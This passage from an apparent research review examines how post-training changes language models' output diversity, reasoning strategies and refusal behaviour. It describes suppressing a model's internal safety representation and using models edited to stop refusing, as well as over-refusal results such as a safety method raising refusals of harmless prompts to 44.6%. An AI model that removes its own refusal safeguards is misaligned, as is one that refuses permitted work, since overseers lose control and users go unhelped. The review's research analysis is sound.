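The two studies seem to disagree about simple choices, because Shapira and colleagues found that aligned models did better on lotteries. One possible reason is that their lottery questions came without history, whereas each Psych-201 transcript contains everything a person did earlier in the session. Base models may be better at picking up a person's habits from earlier choices, which would also explain why they did better in later rounds of bargaining. If so, their advantage in Psych-201 should be much smaller on the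 first choice in each session.

### Why poor prediction is not the same as low diversity

A model with too little variety will often predict people badly because it gives too little probability to less common choices. But a model can also have the right amount of variety and still favour the wrong choices.

Suppose 70% of people accept an offer and 30% reject it. The table shows three models with different predictions. The penalty, which Binz and colleagues also used, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to a person's actual choice, averaged over people. A lower penalty is better.

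| Predicted chance of accepting | Effective number of answers | How often the likelier choice is right | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.8 | 70% | 0.61 |
| 99% | 1.1 | 70% | 1.39 |
| 30% | 1.8 | 30% | 0.95 |

The model that predicts 99% has too little variety but favours the more common choice, while the model that predicts 30% has exactly as much variety as people do but favours the less common one.

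Binz and colleagues found that post-training also reduced accuracy in experiments with a fixed set of options. Greater certainty alone would raise the penalty without making the models' most likely choice wrong more often, so post-training must have changed which choices the models favoured. Narrowing may still account for part of the poorer prediction.

The correlations in Shapira and colleagues' study are also a poor measure of variety, because they stay the same if a model's probabilities all move closer together in proportion. The researchers connect their results to the theory that preference training concentrates probability on high-reward answers, but did not measure how diverse the models' predictions were.

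*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) suggests that a model's answers differ from people's only partly because they are too concentrated on a few options. Across 1,506 opinion questions, the average distance between a small aligned Llama model's distribution of answers and Americans' was 0.22. Choosing the best single temperature, which changes how concentrated the answers are but not which is most likely, reduced the distance to 0.17. Choosing the best temperature for each question, using the human answers, reduced it only to 0.11, so about half of the mismatch remained.

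Concentrating on fewer answers can improve a model's predictions when people mostly agree. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark for simulating groups of people, found that instruction tuning improved predictions on questions with a consensus and worsened them on questions that divided people. In its analysis, better instruction-following helped predictions, while lower entropy hurt them. An average over all questions could hide both effects.

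### Training on human answers

Describing a person in the prompt seems to do little to make a model's judgements more human. Binz and colleagues gave models details such as age, nationality and education, and this changed how well the models predicted individuals by no more than 0.02 standard deviations. Fine-tuning on human behaviour helped more. Centaur, a model trained on the predecessor of Psych-201, improved by an average of 0.28 standard deviations on tasks it had not seen, so post-training does not have to make models worse at predicting people.

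Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2025), in *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity*, tested whether finetuning on a small amount of human data is enough to make LLMs' responses more varied. They used a security experiment in which 929 Americans played robbers. A queen with treasure on two beaches announced where she had added protection, but her announcement could be false. Participants estimated the chances that the new protection was at the first beach only, the second only, or both, and then chose to rob one beach or neither.

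The 929 people gave 340 different combinations of these three estimates. GPT-4.1, prompted with each participant's demographics, gave only 19 across 929 simulations. GPT-4.1 is already aligned, and the study had no base version to compare it with, so this result does not show how much alignment contributed to the difference.

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a quarter of the responses from one, four or all eight of the experiment's treatment groups, which saw different announcements or treasure values. A quarter of one group was only about 30 people. Some versions used random samples, while others balanced the sample across ethnic groups. To test whether the simulated data would lead to the same conclusions as the human data, the researchers repeated the original study's regressions, which relate beliefs and circumstances to decisions. The human data gave 13 statistically significant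 coefficients, and the last column shows how many of these each model reproduced with the right sign.

| Source of answers | Different combinations of beliefs | Significant results reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| People | 340 | – |
| GPT-4.1, untuned | 19 | 2 of 8 |
| Tuned on one group, random | 374 | 0 of 13 |
| Tuned on one group, balanced | 244 | 5 of 13 |
| Tuned on four groups, random | 291 | 9 of 13 |
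| Tuned on four groups, balanced | 278 | 10 of 13 |
| Tuned on eight groups, random | 308 | 7 of 13 |
| Tuned on eight groups, balanced | 338 | 9 of 13 |

The untuned model never chose to rob neither beach, so the researchers could not run the regressions that predict that decision.

A model could clearly produce about as many beliefs as people without producing the same ones. The model with the most combinations reproduced none of the human results. The model tuned on balanced samples from all eight groups came within two of the human count, but it produced significant results for six of the nine coefficients that were not significant in the human data. A second sample of people would probably not reproduce every result either, but it would be surprising if it reproduced none.

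Matching the overall distribution of beliefs would not be enough either, because it doesn't capture how each person's beliefs relate to what they had read or decided. Randomly shuffling the beliefs among the 929 people would remove that connection but leave the same 340 combinations, each exactly as common as before. Fine-tuning brought the models' distributions much closer to people's in every version, but improved the relationships between beliefs and decisions less consistently.

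One of these relationships did become realistic with more data. People robbed the beach they thought most likely to be protected about 25% of the time. Untuned GPT-4.1 did so almost every time, and the two versions tuned on all eight groups did so about 24% of the time.

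## Does training narrow the paths along which a model reasons?

Correct solutions to a maths problem with one right answer can vary only in their method, whereas on opinions and colour associations the answers themselves can vary. For example, one can find that 8^5 × 5^10 × 15^5 has 18 digits by pairing the twos with the fives, which gives 243 × 10^15, or by taking a logarithm. *DyJR* (2026), which proposes a training method meant to preserve variety, reports both methods among a base model's solutions to this problem.

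Ten traces might split between the two methods, or a single trace might use one method and check the result with the other. Training could reduce variety across traces while increasing it within them, for example by making every trace use both methods in the same order.

### Pass@k

Sorting thousands of traces by method is slow, so researchers often rely on an indirect measure, pass@k. This is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over a set of problems. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

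Suppose a base model solves each problem in 10% of attempts. After training, it solves 70% of the problems in 90% of attempts and never solves the rest.

| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 63% |
| 5 | 41% | 70% |
| 12 | 72% | 70% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 70% |

The trained model does much better with one attempt per problem, but the base model overtakes it at twelve attempts. More attempts don't help the trained model with the remaining 30% of problems, because every reasoning path it takes on them leads to a wrong answer.

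Pass@k is a poor measure of how many strategies a model uses. A model that solves a problem with only one strategy scores the same as a model that solves it equally often with five, and a model that never solves it may be failing in one way or in many. *EliteReplay* (2026) proposes counting the distinct strategies among the correct attempts instead. That count equals pass@k only when all the correct attempts at each problem share one strategy.

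### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families before and after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. They tested the models on maths, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the earlier versions caught up and overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

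In their own training run, Yue and colleagues found that pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 steadily fell. Raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's did not close the gap. They conclude that this training makes a model find correct routes more often but doesn't give it new ones. On one set of competition problems, the base model could also solve nearly every problem the trained model solved. They also found that the base model gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they tested this on only two problems.

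None of this can simply be attributed to alignment, because this kind of training does not reward helpfulness, tone or safety. The maths experiments started from base models, so neither model in each pair had received preference or safety training. A finished assistant has often had all three kinds of training, and safety training may affect its reasoning traces on sensitive requests in other ways.

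Training on another model's traces had the opposite effect on pass@k. A Qwen model fine-tuned on traces from DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, solved more problems than its base model however many attempts both had. Olmo 3 Think also learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces, and its answers lost most of their variety at that stage. The models and tasks differ, but together these results suggest that a model can learn to solve more problems while its answers become more alike.

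### Lucky answers and small samples

A program that checks only the final answer also accepts right answers reached by bad reasoning, and this is more likely to happen at least once as a model makes more attempts. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore had another model also judge the reasoning. When they counted an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct, a trained 32-billion-parameter Qwen model beat its base model at every number of attempts they tested, up to 1,024.

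Yue and colleagues had anticipated this objection and read some of the traces themselves. Their base model rarely solved 25 of the school maths problems in GSM8K, but it produced at least one sound solution to 24 of them. These manual checks covered few problems, while Wen and colleagues relied on an 8-billion-parameter judge model that they had checked by hand. Lucky answers may well explain part of the crossing in maths. They are a poor explanation for the crossing that Yue and colleagues also found in programming, because passing every test by luck is very unlikely.

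Some of the crossings may also be due to chance. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, retested nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used. In all four, the base model overtook the trained one, at somewhere between 25 and 74 attempts. But only one of these crossings was statistically significant, and it lost significance after a correction for the number of models tested. The tests often had little power, so this doesn't show that the other crossings were illusory. In a simulation based on the results for one of the nine models, the test detected the loss only 21% of the time.

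The limit on response length also matters, because a model that runs out of tokens before it answers gets no credit. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, one model ran out on 30.6% of its attempts before reinforcement learning and 12.2% afterwards. No crossing appeared at that limit, but a statistically supported one appeared at 32,000 tokens. A short limit can therefore hide a crossing by lowering the earlier model's score more than the later model's.

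### Longer or different training

Some researchers have argued that the crossing appears because training stops too early. The developers of ProRL, a small model given prolonged reinforcement learning, reported that it stayed ahead of its starting model, according to *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026). Yang tested ProRL and three other models on 1,060 competition problems, with 128 attempts at each and a limit of about 32,000 tokens. The table shows the trained model's lead over its starting model, in percentage points.

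| Model | Lead at 1 attempt | Lead at 128 attempts | Crossing statistically supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5B | 7.6 | −2.0 | yes |
| ProRL, 1.5B | 11.4 | −2.1 | yes |
| AceReason, 7B | 5.3 | 0.8 | no |
| Skywork-OR1, 7B | 3.7 | −0.1 | no |

Prolonged training evidently did not remove the crossing in ProRL. But the losses are small, and the two larger models show no clear loss, though they might have fallen behind with more attempts. When Yang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter base model with four versions of the same reinforcement learning method, all four trained models fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096. A model trained with supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning stayed ahead throughout. Unlike Yang's starting model, those in the table were not base models, because they had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's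 traces.

Yang traces the late losses to the 2–3% of problems that the starting model could solve but the trained model never did. ProRL's starting model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts, but after training, ProRL solved one of them 105 times and the other never. On problems like the second, the trained model usually finished its reasoning and repeatedly reached the same wrong answer, often the starting model's most common mistake.

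Continuing ordinary training can narrow a model's reasoning further. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same maths problems for 20 epochs. Between the fifth epoch and the last, its average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

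They blame the choice of problems to train on. The model attempts each problem eight times before every update. If it has a one-in-eight chance of solving a problem, it will almost certainly succeed at least once in 256 attempts, so more training on that problem can hardly improve pass@256 but can still make the model's solutions more alike. This reasoning is slightly too strong, because a model that succeeds once in eight attempts may have been lucky on a problem it solves much less often.

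When Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Even ordinary training enabled the model to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but the trained model failed a larger number that the base model could solve. Overall pass@k can therefore fall even when training makes some new problems solvable.

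The effect also depends on the task and the training data. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen base model on maths problems. On BoxNet, a task the base model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34.0% to 51.0%. But their most common result, especially in maths, was a higher pass@1 and a lower pass@1024. Adding programming problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change in pass@1024 on one programming benchmark.

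The crossing is common, but changing which problems the model learns from sometimes prevents it. Training longer on the same problems doesn't reliably do so.

### Counting the routes

Cheng and colleagues also counted strategies directly. They took 240 questions from six benchmarks and sampled 16 responses to each from the base model and 16 from the version trained on maths. A language model then described the strategy in each response and grouped the responses by strategy, ignoring differences in notation or arithmetic. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 in the base model to 2.66 in the trained model, with the largest falls in programming. On one programming question, the base model used three strategies across its 16 responses, while the trained model used one of those three, binary search, in all 16.

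However, 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a route that did not appear in the base model's 16 responses to the same question. On another programming question, the base model compared every pair of positions each time, whereas the trained model used binary search in 11 of its 16 responses. This is weak evidence that training created new routes, because a route that the base model takes 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 responses.

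The fall from 3.24 to 2.66 may also overstate the loss of useful variety, since the count includes approaches that led to wrong answers. The number of possible approaches depends on the problem. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) selected problems with at least three workable approaches, because very easy and very hard ones often allowed few. Its model judge agreed fairly well with human labels on 50 test problems, which suggests that such judges can distinguish differences in approach from differences in phrasing.

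Training that narrows a model's answers to some questions may also narrow its answers to others. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared equal numbers of answers from a model during reinforcement learning and from its base model. The model in training gave fewer distinct answers, even to questions it had not yet solved. It had no correct answer to settle on for those questions, so the narrowing probably came from what it had learned on other questions.

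Some training methods can reduce the loss of reasoning strategies. The method in *DyJR* kept more strategies than standard training did, though fewer than the base model had. The method in *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) rewards a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers and for reasoning in new ways. Among pairs of correct solutions to the same problem, the share that used different approaches rose from 11.1% to 22.2%. The paper calls this result exploratory, as it comes from only 25 pairs before training and 51 after.

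### Several voices in one trace

Variety within a trace seems to move in the other direction. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, argue that reasoning models work through problems by simulating a conversation between different points of view. For 8,262 problems, they collected traces from two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and from ordinary instruction-tuned models, including, for each reasoning model, one built on the same base model.

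A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, estimated how many perspectives each trace contained. It then filled in a short personality questionnaire for each perspective, described that perspective's expertise, and assigned every word of the trace to one of the perspectives. In one task, DeepSeek-R1 had to rewrite the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire". The judge found seven perspectives in its trace, including one that proposed alternatives and another that objected when those alternatives added new ideas. It found only one in the trace from DeepSeek-V3, the instruction-tuned counterpart.

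The researchers also had the judge count conversational behaviours, such as asking and answering a question or switching to another approach. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often these behaviours appeared in the reasoning models' traces than in their counterparts', after adjusting for the problem and trace length.

| Behaviour | DeepSeek-R1 | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Asking and answering questions | 34.5 | 45.9 |
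| Shifting perspective | 21.3 | 37.8 |
| Reconciling views | 19.1 | 34.4 |

The perspectives in the reasoning models' traces also differed more in expertise and in most personality traits.

To validate the judge, Kim and colleagues gave it transcripts of 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers had a correlation of 0.86 with the true numbers, and in debates with two speakers it assigned 82% of the words correctly. This shows that it can separate real people in a debate, but it is harder to establish that it can count perspectives in a trace, because there is no true number to compare with. The judge might mistake a single line of reasoning that stops to correct itself for two speakers.

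The comparison also leaves out base models, so it cannot show whether reasoning training added these perspectives or ordinary instruction tuning had removed them. Controlled training runs are more informative on this question. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a base model, on an arithmetic puzzle that involved combining given numbers to reach a target. They rewarded only correct answers and the correct format. Accuracy rose from near zero to about 58% over 250 steps. Questions and conflicts between views became more common, although they were not rewarded. Shifts of perspective also increased until about step 160, then declined as the model found answers with fewer changes of approach.

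In a further test, the researchers first fine-tuned the Qwen model on solutions to the same problems, written as either dialogues or monologues. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, the dialogue version reached about 38% accuracy and the monologue version 28%. The gap was larger with a small Llama model, where the dialogue version reached 40% and the monologue version 18% after 150 steps. These runs suggest that a conversational format helps small models learn, though it may mainly have made learning faster, since the Qwen model without this fine-tuning eventually caught up with the dialogue version.

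*Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) found that reinforcement learning made a model combine several approaches in a single trace more often. The model had first been trained on up to 16 ways of solving each problem. On a set of competition problems, the share of its traces that combined approaches rose from 23.3% before reinforcement learning to 56.7% afterwards. The effect was weaker when the earlier training had included fewer approaches, so it may not occur in models without this preparation.

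These results are compatible with the narrowing across traces. Kim and colleagues did not test whether repeated attempts at a problem bring up different perspectives, so DeepSeek-R1 might produce the same proposer and the same critic every time.

### Traces from people and models

In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) compared models' reasoning traces with recordings of people thinking aloud. They labelled passages with 28 elements of reasoning, such as setting goals, checking a result, working backwards and changing how one represents the problem.

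The Decoder's *New study maps how AI models think* describes the first version of the study, which had 171,485 traces from 17 models but only 54 from people. People switched more readily between strategies and representations and reflected more on their progress, while models tended to write long, repetitive, linear chains. On a checkerboard puzzle, one person argued briefly from the colours of the squares, while DeepSeek-R1 listed coordinates one by one and took more than 7,000 tokens to reach a similar abstraction. As problems became less clearly defined, the models used a narrower range of elements, although a wider range was associated with success on such problems.

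The revised paper has 1,346 human traces on 30 problems that the models also solved, and its conclusions are more qualified. People also used fewer elements on less clearly defined problems, so this narrowing is not unique to models. The models could produce nearly every element, but they did less to monitor and control their reasoning on such problems. They most often began building a solution before working out what the problem involved, whereas in successful traces both people and models first identified the problem's important features. When people went wrong, their reasoning became less coherent and they commented more on their own uncertainty or limits, while models' wrong traces still read coherently.

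Li and colleagues also found that the strongest models did 9.7 percentage points better on less clearly defined problems when the prompt prescribed a structure taken from successful traces. Those models could evidently reason in ways they did not use by default. Weaker models did worse with the same help. Comparing models with people cannot establish which stage of training caused the models' habits. The Decoder mentions one possible source, the machine-written traces on which open models train.

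### What a trace shows about the reasoning

Comparisons like these treat a written trace as a record of how the model reached its answer. Writing the trace clearly matters, since Olmo 3 Think was less accurate without it. Kim and colleagues strengthened an internal feature associated with expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!", in a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The model's traces became more conversational, and its accuracy on the arithmetic puzzle rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. But the intervention changed the model's internal state directly, so the conversational text may have been a side effect of whatever improved the answers.

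The answer also doesn't always follow from the written steps. Wen and colleagues found that base models often reach correct answers through wrong or incomplete reasoning. Yang tested the opposite case by giving trained models the opening of a correct solution, up to 4,096 tokens long, to problems they had stopped solving. The models still failed on most of these problems. According to The Decoder, Li and colleagues warn that written steps don't necessarily show whether a model understands a problem or is reusing a familiar pattern.

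This is less of a problem for counting routes in programming, because the finished program shows whether it uses binary search or compares every pair. But a perspective within a trace may not be visible in the answer. A model might write an objection and then dismiss it simply because its training text often did so, without the objection affecting the outcome. Researchers could test this by removing or reversing the objection partway through a trace and checking whether the final answer changes.

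## What does safety training change in particular?

Safety training is only one of many differences between a finished assistant and its base model. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) compares how often base models and the fine-tuned versions that developers release mention different climate solutions. The released versions have typically also had instruction tuning and alignment, so if they mention fewer solutions, the comparison cannot show whether safety examples, human ratings or narrow training data caused the drop.

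### The comparison that would isolate it

To isolate the effect of safety training, a researcher would train two copies of one base model on the same general data, adding safety examples for one copy and the same number of examples unrelated to safety for the other, so that both get the same amount of training. The researcher would then sample many answers to harmless prompts from each copy and compare how varied they are.

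Outsiders cannot isolate the effect of safety training in released models, because developers rarely publish their safety data or a version trained only to be helpful. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, therefore trained their own pair of models from the base version of Qwen3-8B. Both copies were trained on the same 60,000 multilingual instructions. One was then trained on 20,000 more instructions of the same kind, and the other on 20,000 English safety examples chosen using the published recipe for Olmo 3.

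The researchers gave both copies harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process, and had GPT-5-mini judge which answer was more helpful. The copy without safety examples had a win rate of 57.9% in English but averaged 41.6% across four other languages, where the safety-trained copy did better. The two sets of extra examples differed in language and probably style as well as safety, so even this comparison does not fully isolate the effect of safety training. It also does not measure variety, but sampling repeated answers from the same two copies would be a good way to do so.

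Other studies vary the amount of safety data with looser controls. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an early family of chat models, kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and increased the safety examples from none to about 100,000. In *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024), the mixture without safety data had 60,000 examples and the mixture with 15% safety data had 35,457, so the two also differed in the amount of general data.

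Safety data seems to have little effect on general ability. *Tulu 3* (2024) found that removing it from supervised fine-tuning left most skills other than safety roughly unchanged. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) found no harm to general capabilities from adding some safety data, but found that adding too much made models overcautious. Neither result rules out a loss of variety, because a model can keep its skills while its answers become more alike.

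Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, came closer to the missing experiment. They trained a fine-tuned LLaMA-7B with four preference-training methods, using a mixture of roughly 9,700 general and 10,800 safety examples, and measured the variety of 16 answers to each test prompt. An average of three diversity measures differed little between methods, but embedding similarity suggested that preference training generally made answers less varied than after supervised fine-tuning. Because all the methods used the mixed data, either kind of example could have caused the loss of variety.

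There appears to be no published study that varies the amount of safety data and measures the diversity of answers to harmless prompts.

### Suppressing the safety representation

Another approach is to take a finished model and disable part of what makes it refuse. Kim, Street and colleagues did this in *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026) with three aligned models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They found a pattern in each model's internal activity that distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, and suppressed it while the model was running.

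Before and after the change, the researchers gave the models 18 questions from a modified psychological questionnaire, such as "To what extent does the ocean have consciousness?" The models answered on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers also asked five questions about whether the model itself had traits such as consciousness or a soul, and one about belief in God. They asked each model every question 100 times at temperature 1. The table shows how much the average rating rose when they suppressed the safety representation.

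| Mind attributed to | All three models | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 2.3 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| Robots and other technology | 2.1 | 1.6 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| Natural objects, such as the ocean | 2.3 | 1.4 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Animals | 1.6 | 0.9 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| People | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| The model itself | 2.1 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| *Belief in God* | 2.9 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 0.0 |

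The researchers also compared the models' ratings with those of 500 Americans. Unaltered models attributed less mind than people did to chatbots, technology, natural objects and animals. With the safety representation suppressed, the models attributed more mind than people did to everything except animals, so suppressing it did not simply restore human-like ratings.

The result for belief in God is much less secure. Gemma-2-9B showed no change, and when the models answered without first writing out their reasoning, the average rise was only 0.4. The other rises in the table were broadly similar with and without written reasoning, although their sizes varied for individual models.

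Suppressing the representation had little effect on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe or want. In one test question, a can of soup contains broken glass, and Sarah puts it in her shopping basket. To predict that she will pay for it, a model has to account for the fact that she doesn't know about the glass. Accuracy on three such tests changed by +2.4, −4.2 and +0.8 percentage points, none of which was statistically significant. But the margins of error are wide enough to allow a loss of about 9 points on the second test, so a moderate effect is still possible.

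Kim, Street and colleagues also compared the internal representations of Llama-3-8B's base and instruction-tuned versions. In the base model, the direction that represented attributing minds to things was almost at right angles to the safety direction, and so nearly unrelated to it. After instruction tuning, the two directions were partly opposed. This shift did not appear for questions about physical properties of the same things, such as a robot's durability, so it seems to concern minds rather than robots or animals as topics. But the two versions differ in all of their post-training, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of safety training.

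The paper concludes that training models to refuse malicious requests unintentionally suppresses mind attribution. Its evidence is that only 6 of the 260 harmful prompts used to find the safety representation presupposed to any degree that the AI has a mind. But the researchers assembled those prompts themselves, so the prompts don't show what Meta or Google used in training. Either company could have trained its models directly to deny having feelings.

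The method is also poorly suited to detecting a general narrowing. The researchers chose a representation whose removal had little effect on the models' responses to harmless instructions. This helps avoid damaging the models, but it screens out any broad effect that safety training might have had on those responses.

The reported figures are average ratings, which do not measure variety. If a model always answered 1 before the change and always answered 3 afterwards, its average rating would rise by two points while its effective number of answers stayed at one. The 100 answers already collected for each question are enough to calculate the spread.

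### Deciding whether to refuse

Safety training might also narrow how a model reasons about a sensitive request. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested whether writing a reasoning trace changes a model's decision to refuse or comply. They used four open reasoning models (Qwen3-8B, Olmo 3 Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B), 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 harmless ones. For each prompt, they sampled 32 responses with thinking and 32 without, and used a vote of four classifiers to decide whether each response was a refusal.

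Thinking did not change the majority decision for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and prompt set. Where it did, three of the models became more willing to comply in general, while GPT-OSS-20B became more likely to refuse. No model became better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

The decision whether to refuse also seems to form early. A simple classifier that used only the model's internal state at the first token of the trace predicted the eventual decision with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95. When the researchers cut traces after the first fifth and sampled eight responses from that point, the responses mostly agreed on whether to refuse. Their average disagreement was below 0.2, compared with 0.875 for decisions made by coin toss.

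Ri and colleagues then examined the points where a trace switched between leaning towards refusal and towards compliance. They cut the trace before and after each switch and sampled 100 responses from each point. Between 15% and 34% of traces contained a switch, and 71% to 92% of the switches had no statistically significant effect on the decision. About three quarters came when at least 95% of responses already went the same way. The switches that did have an effect nearly always moved the decision in the direction the text implied, so some traces do seem to contain real deliberation.

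These results are good evidence that the written debate in a trace often has little influence on refusal. An unchanged decision is weaker evidence that a model didn't deliberate, because many requests are clear enough that careful thought would lead to the same decision. A majority vote can also hide a change, since a prompt whose refusal rate rose from 55% to 95% would count as unchanged. The researchers also tried measures that counted smaller shifts, but still found no consistent improvement from thinking.

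The study cannot show how varied a model's answers are when it complies. A model that always agrees to write a story would count as consistently compliant whether it produced the same plot every time or a different one on each attempt. Ri and colleagues also do not establish which stage of training makes the decision to refuse so predictable.

Extra safety training can reduce variety by causing more refusals. The study tested six published methods of further safety training on the same four models. One method, ThinkSafe, cut Qwen3-8B's compliance with harmful prompts from 86.9% to 30.9%, but raised its refusal rate on harmless prompts from 6.0% to 44.6%. Another method, STAR-1, had the opposite effect on GPT-OSS-20B, lowering its refusal rate on harmless prompts from 44.9% to 14.8% and raising its compliance with harmful ones from 26.5% to 71.7%.

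Suppose a model gives ten equally common answers to a harmless question, and safety training makes it refuse some of the time without changing the relative frequency of the other answers. If all refusals count as one answer, refusing 45% of the time reduces the effective number of answers from 10 to about 7.1, and refusing 90% of the time reduces it to about 1.7. The number would not change for questions that the model never refuses.

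### A selective change or a general narrowing?

Some evidence suggests that safety training mainly affects answers to sensitive prompts. In a separate experiment, Yoon and colleagues compared released models with copies edited to stop them refusing. On harmless prompts that looked dangerous, the edited copy of Gemma-3-27B had a win rate 19.3 percentage points higher in other languages than in English. On 300 ordinary instructions, the gap was only 6.2 points. For Qwen2.5-72B, the gap was 10.9 points on the first set and almost zero on the second. The gap between languages therefore depends largely on prompts that trigger a model's safety behaviour, but the experiment doesn't show how much safety training changes answers to ordinary prompts overall.

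Yoon and colleagues also argue that safety training makes answers less informative even when a model complies. When both the aligned model and the edited copy answered, a judge model most often cited usefulness or comprehensiveness as the reason for its preference. However, these reasons applied to whichever answer won, and in English the aligned version of Gemma won far more often than the edited copy. The judge's explanations are therefore weak evidence that safety training removes detail. They also concern single answers rather than variety across many.

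Writers have reported both kinds of narrowing. In *Creative Writing with an AI-Powered Writing Assistant* (2022), one writer found that a tool built on Google's LaMDA "seemed very reluctant to generate people doing mean things". Google had fine-tuned LaMDA on conversations that people had labelled safe and sensible, so safety training plausibly made the tool avoid such content in particular. A participant in *Creativity Support in the Age of Large Language Models* (2023) complained more broadly that "every story ends with a moralizing conclusion". Either safety training or general preference training may have caused those endings. If it was safety training, its effect extended far beyond dark subjects. Both studies used models that are now old, and neither compared versions with and without safety training.

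Over all of post-training, the Think lineage's diversity fell most steeply on contested values and TruthfulQA, but Karouzos and colleagues attribute these losses to its two teacher models.

The evidence fits a selective change better than a general narrowing, but mainly because researchers have looked for effects on sensitive topics and not on ordinary ones. A selective change could still affect many harmless conversations. For example, suppressing the safety representation raised the models' ratings on questions few people would consider dangerous, such as whether a cheetah has emotions.

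## How do the causal models of people and language models compare?

A rating of how conscious the ocean is measures a single belief, but beliefs about causes usually depend on one another. For example, someone who blames new housing for traffic probably also has a view on how the new residents travel. Researchers can compare these sets of related beliefs by turning them into causal maps.

### Eliciting and measuring a map

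The simplest way to get a causal map is to ask someone to draw one. A researcher can also build a map from what a person has said or written, or ask for probability judgements and work out which causal beliefs would produce them. The method can affect the result, since people will probably leave out minor links when they draw a map freely but may agree to links they would never have drawn when they are asked about every pair of factors.

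Suppose two residents draw causal maps of the same six factors: new housing, cancelled buses, car use, traffic, late buses and road building. The first draws five arrows. New housing and cancelled buses both increase car use, car use increases traffic, and traffic leads to late buses and road building. The second draws the same five arrows and adds four more, from late buses to cancelled buses, from road building to car use, and from both new housing and cancelled buses directly to traffic.

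| Measure | First map | Second map |
|---|---|---|
| Factors | 6 | 6 |
| Arrows | 5 | 9 |
| Density | 5/30, or 0.17 | 9/30, or 0.30 |
| Longest path, in arrows | 3 | 4 |
| Feedback loops | 0 | 3 |

Density is the number of arrows divided by the number there could be. Each of the six factors could have an arrow to any of the other five, so there could be 30 arrows. A path follows the arrows without visiting any factor twice. A feedback loop follows the arrows back to the factor where it started. For example, cancelled buses increase car use, which increases traffic, which makes buses late and leads to more cancellations.

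These are all measures of complexity. Ten identical copies of the second map would each be more complex than the first map but together would have no diversity, so measuring diversity requires comparing maps with each other. A simple measure of overlap is the number of arrows that appear in both maps divided by the number that appear in either. This is 5/9, or 0.56, for the two residents and 1 for any two of the identical copies.

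Overlap is harder to measure when people use different names for the same factor, such as "late buses" and "bus delays". Liu, Yang and Jalali (2025) tested four measures that compare names and five that compare structure in *Measuring Similarity in Causal Graphs*. They had GPT-4o-mini generate 2,000 variations on one diagram of population growth and resources, ranging from perfect matches to unrelated diagrams. They recommend using several measures because each captured a different aspect of similarity. One of the structural measures, for example, ignores whether an arrow stands for an increase or a decrease, so it could score two residents as agreeing when one thinks new roads relieve traffic and the other thinks they make it worse.

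### Theories from scientists and models

*Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues, 2026) compared causal diagrams by 13 professors, 60 doctoral students and 25 language-model configurations. The models included versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Qwen, DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral. The researchers used the models through their ordinary chat interfaces, without browsing or other tools.

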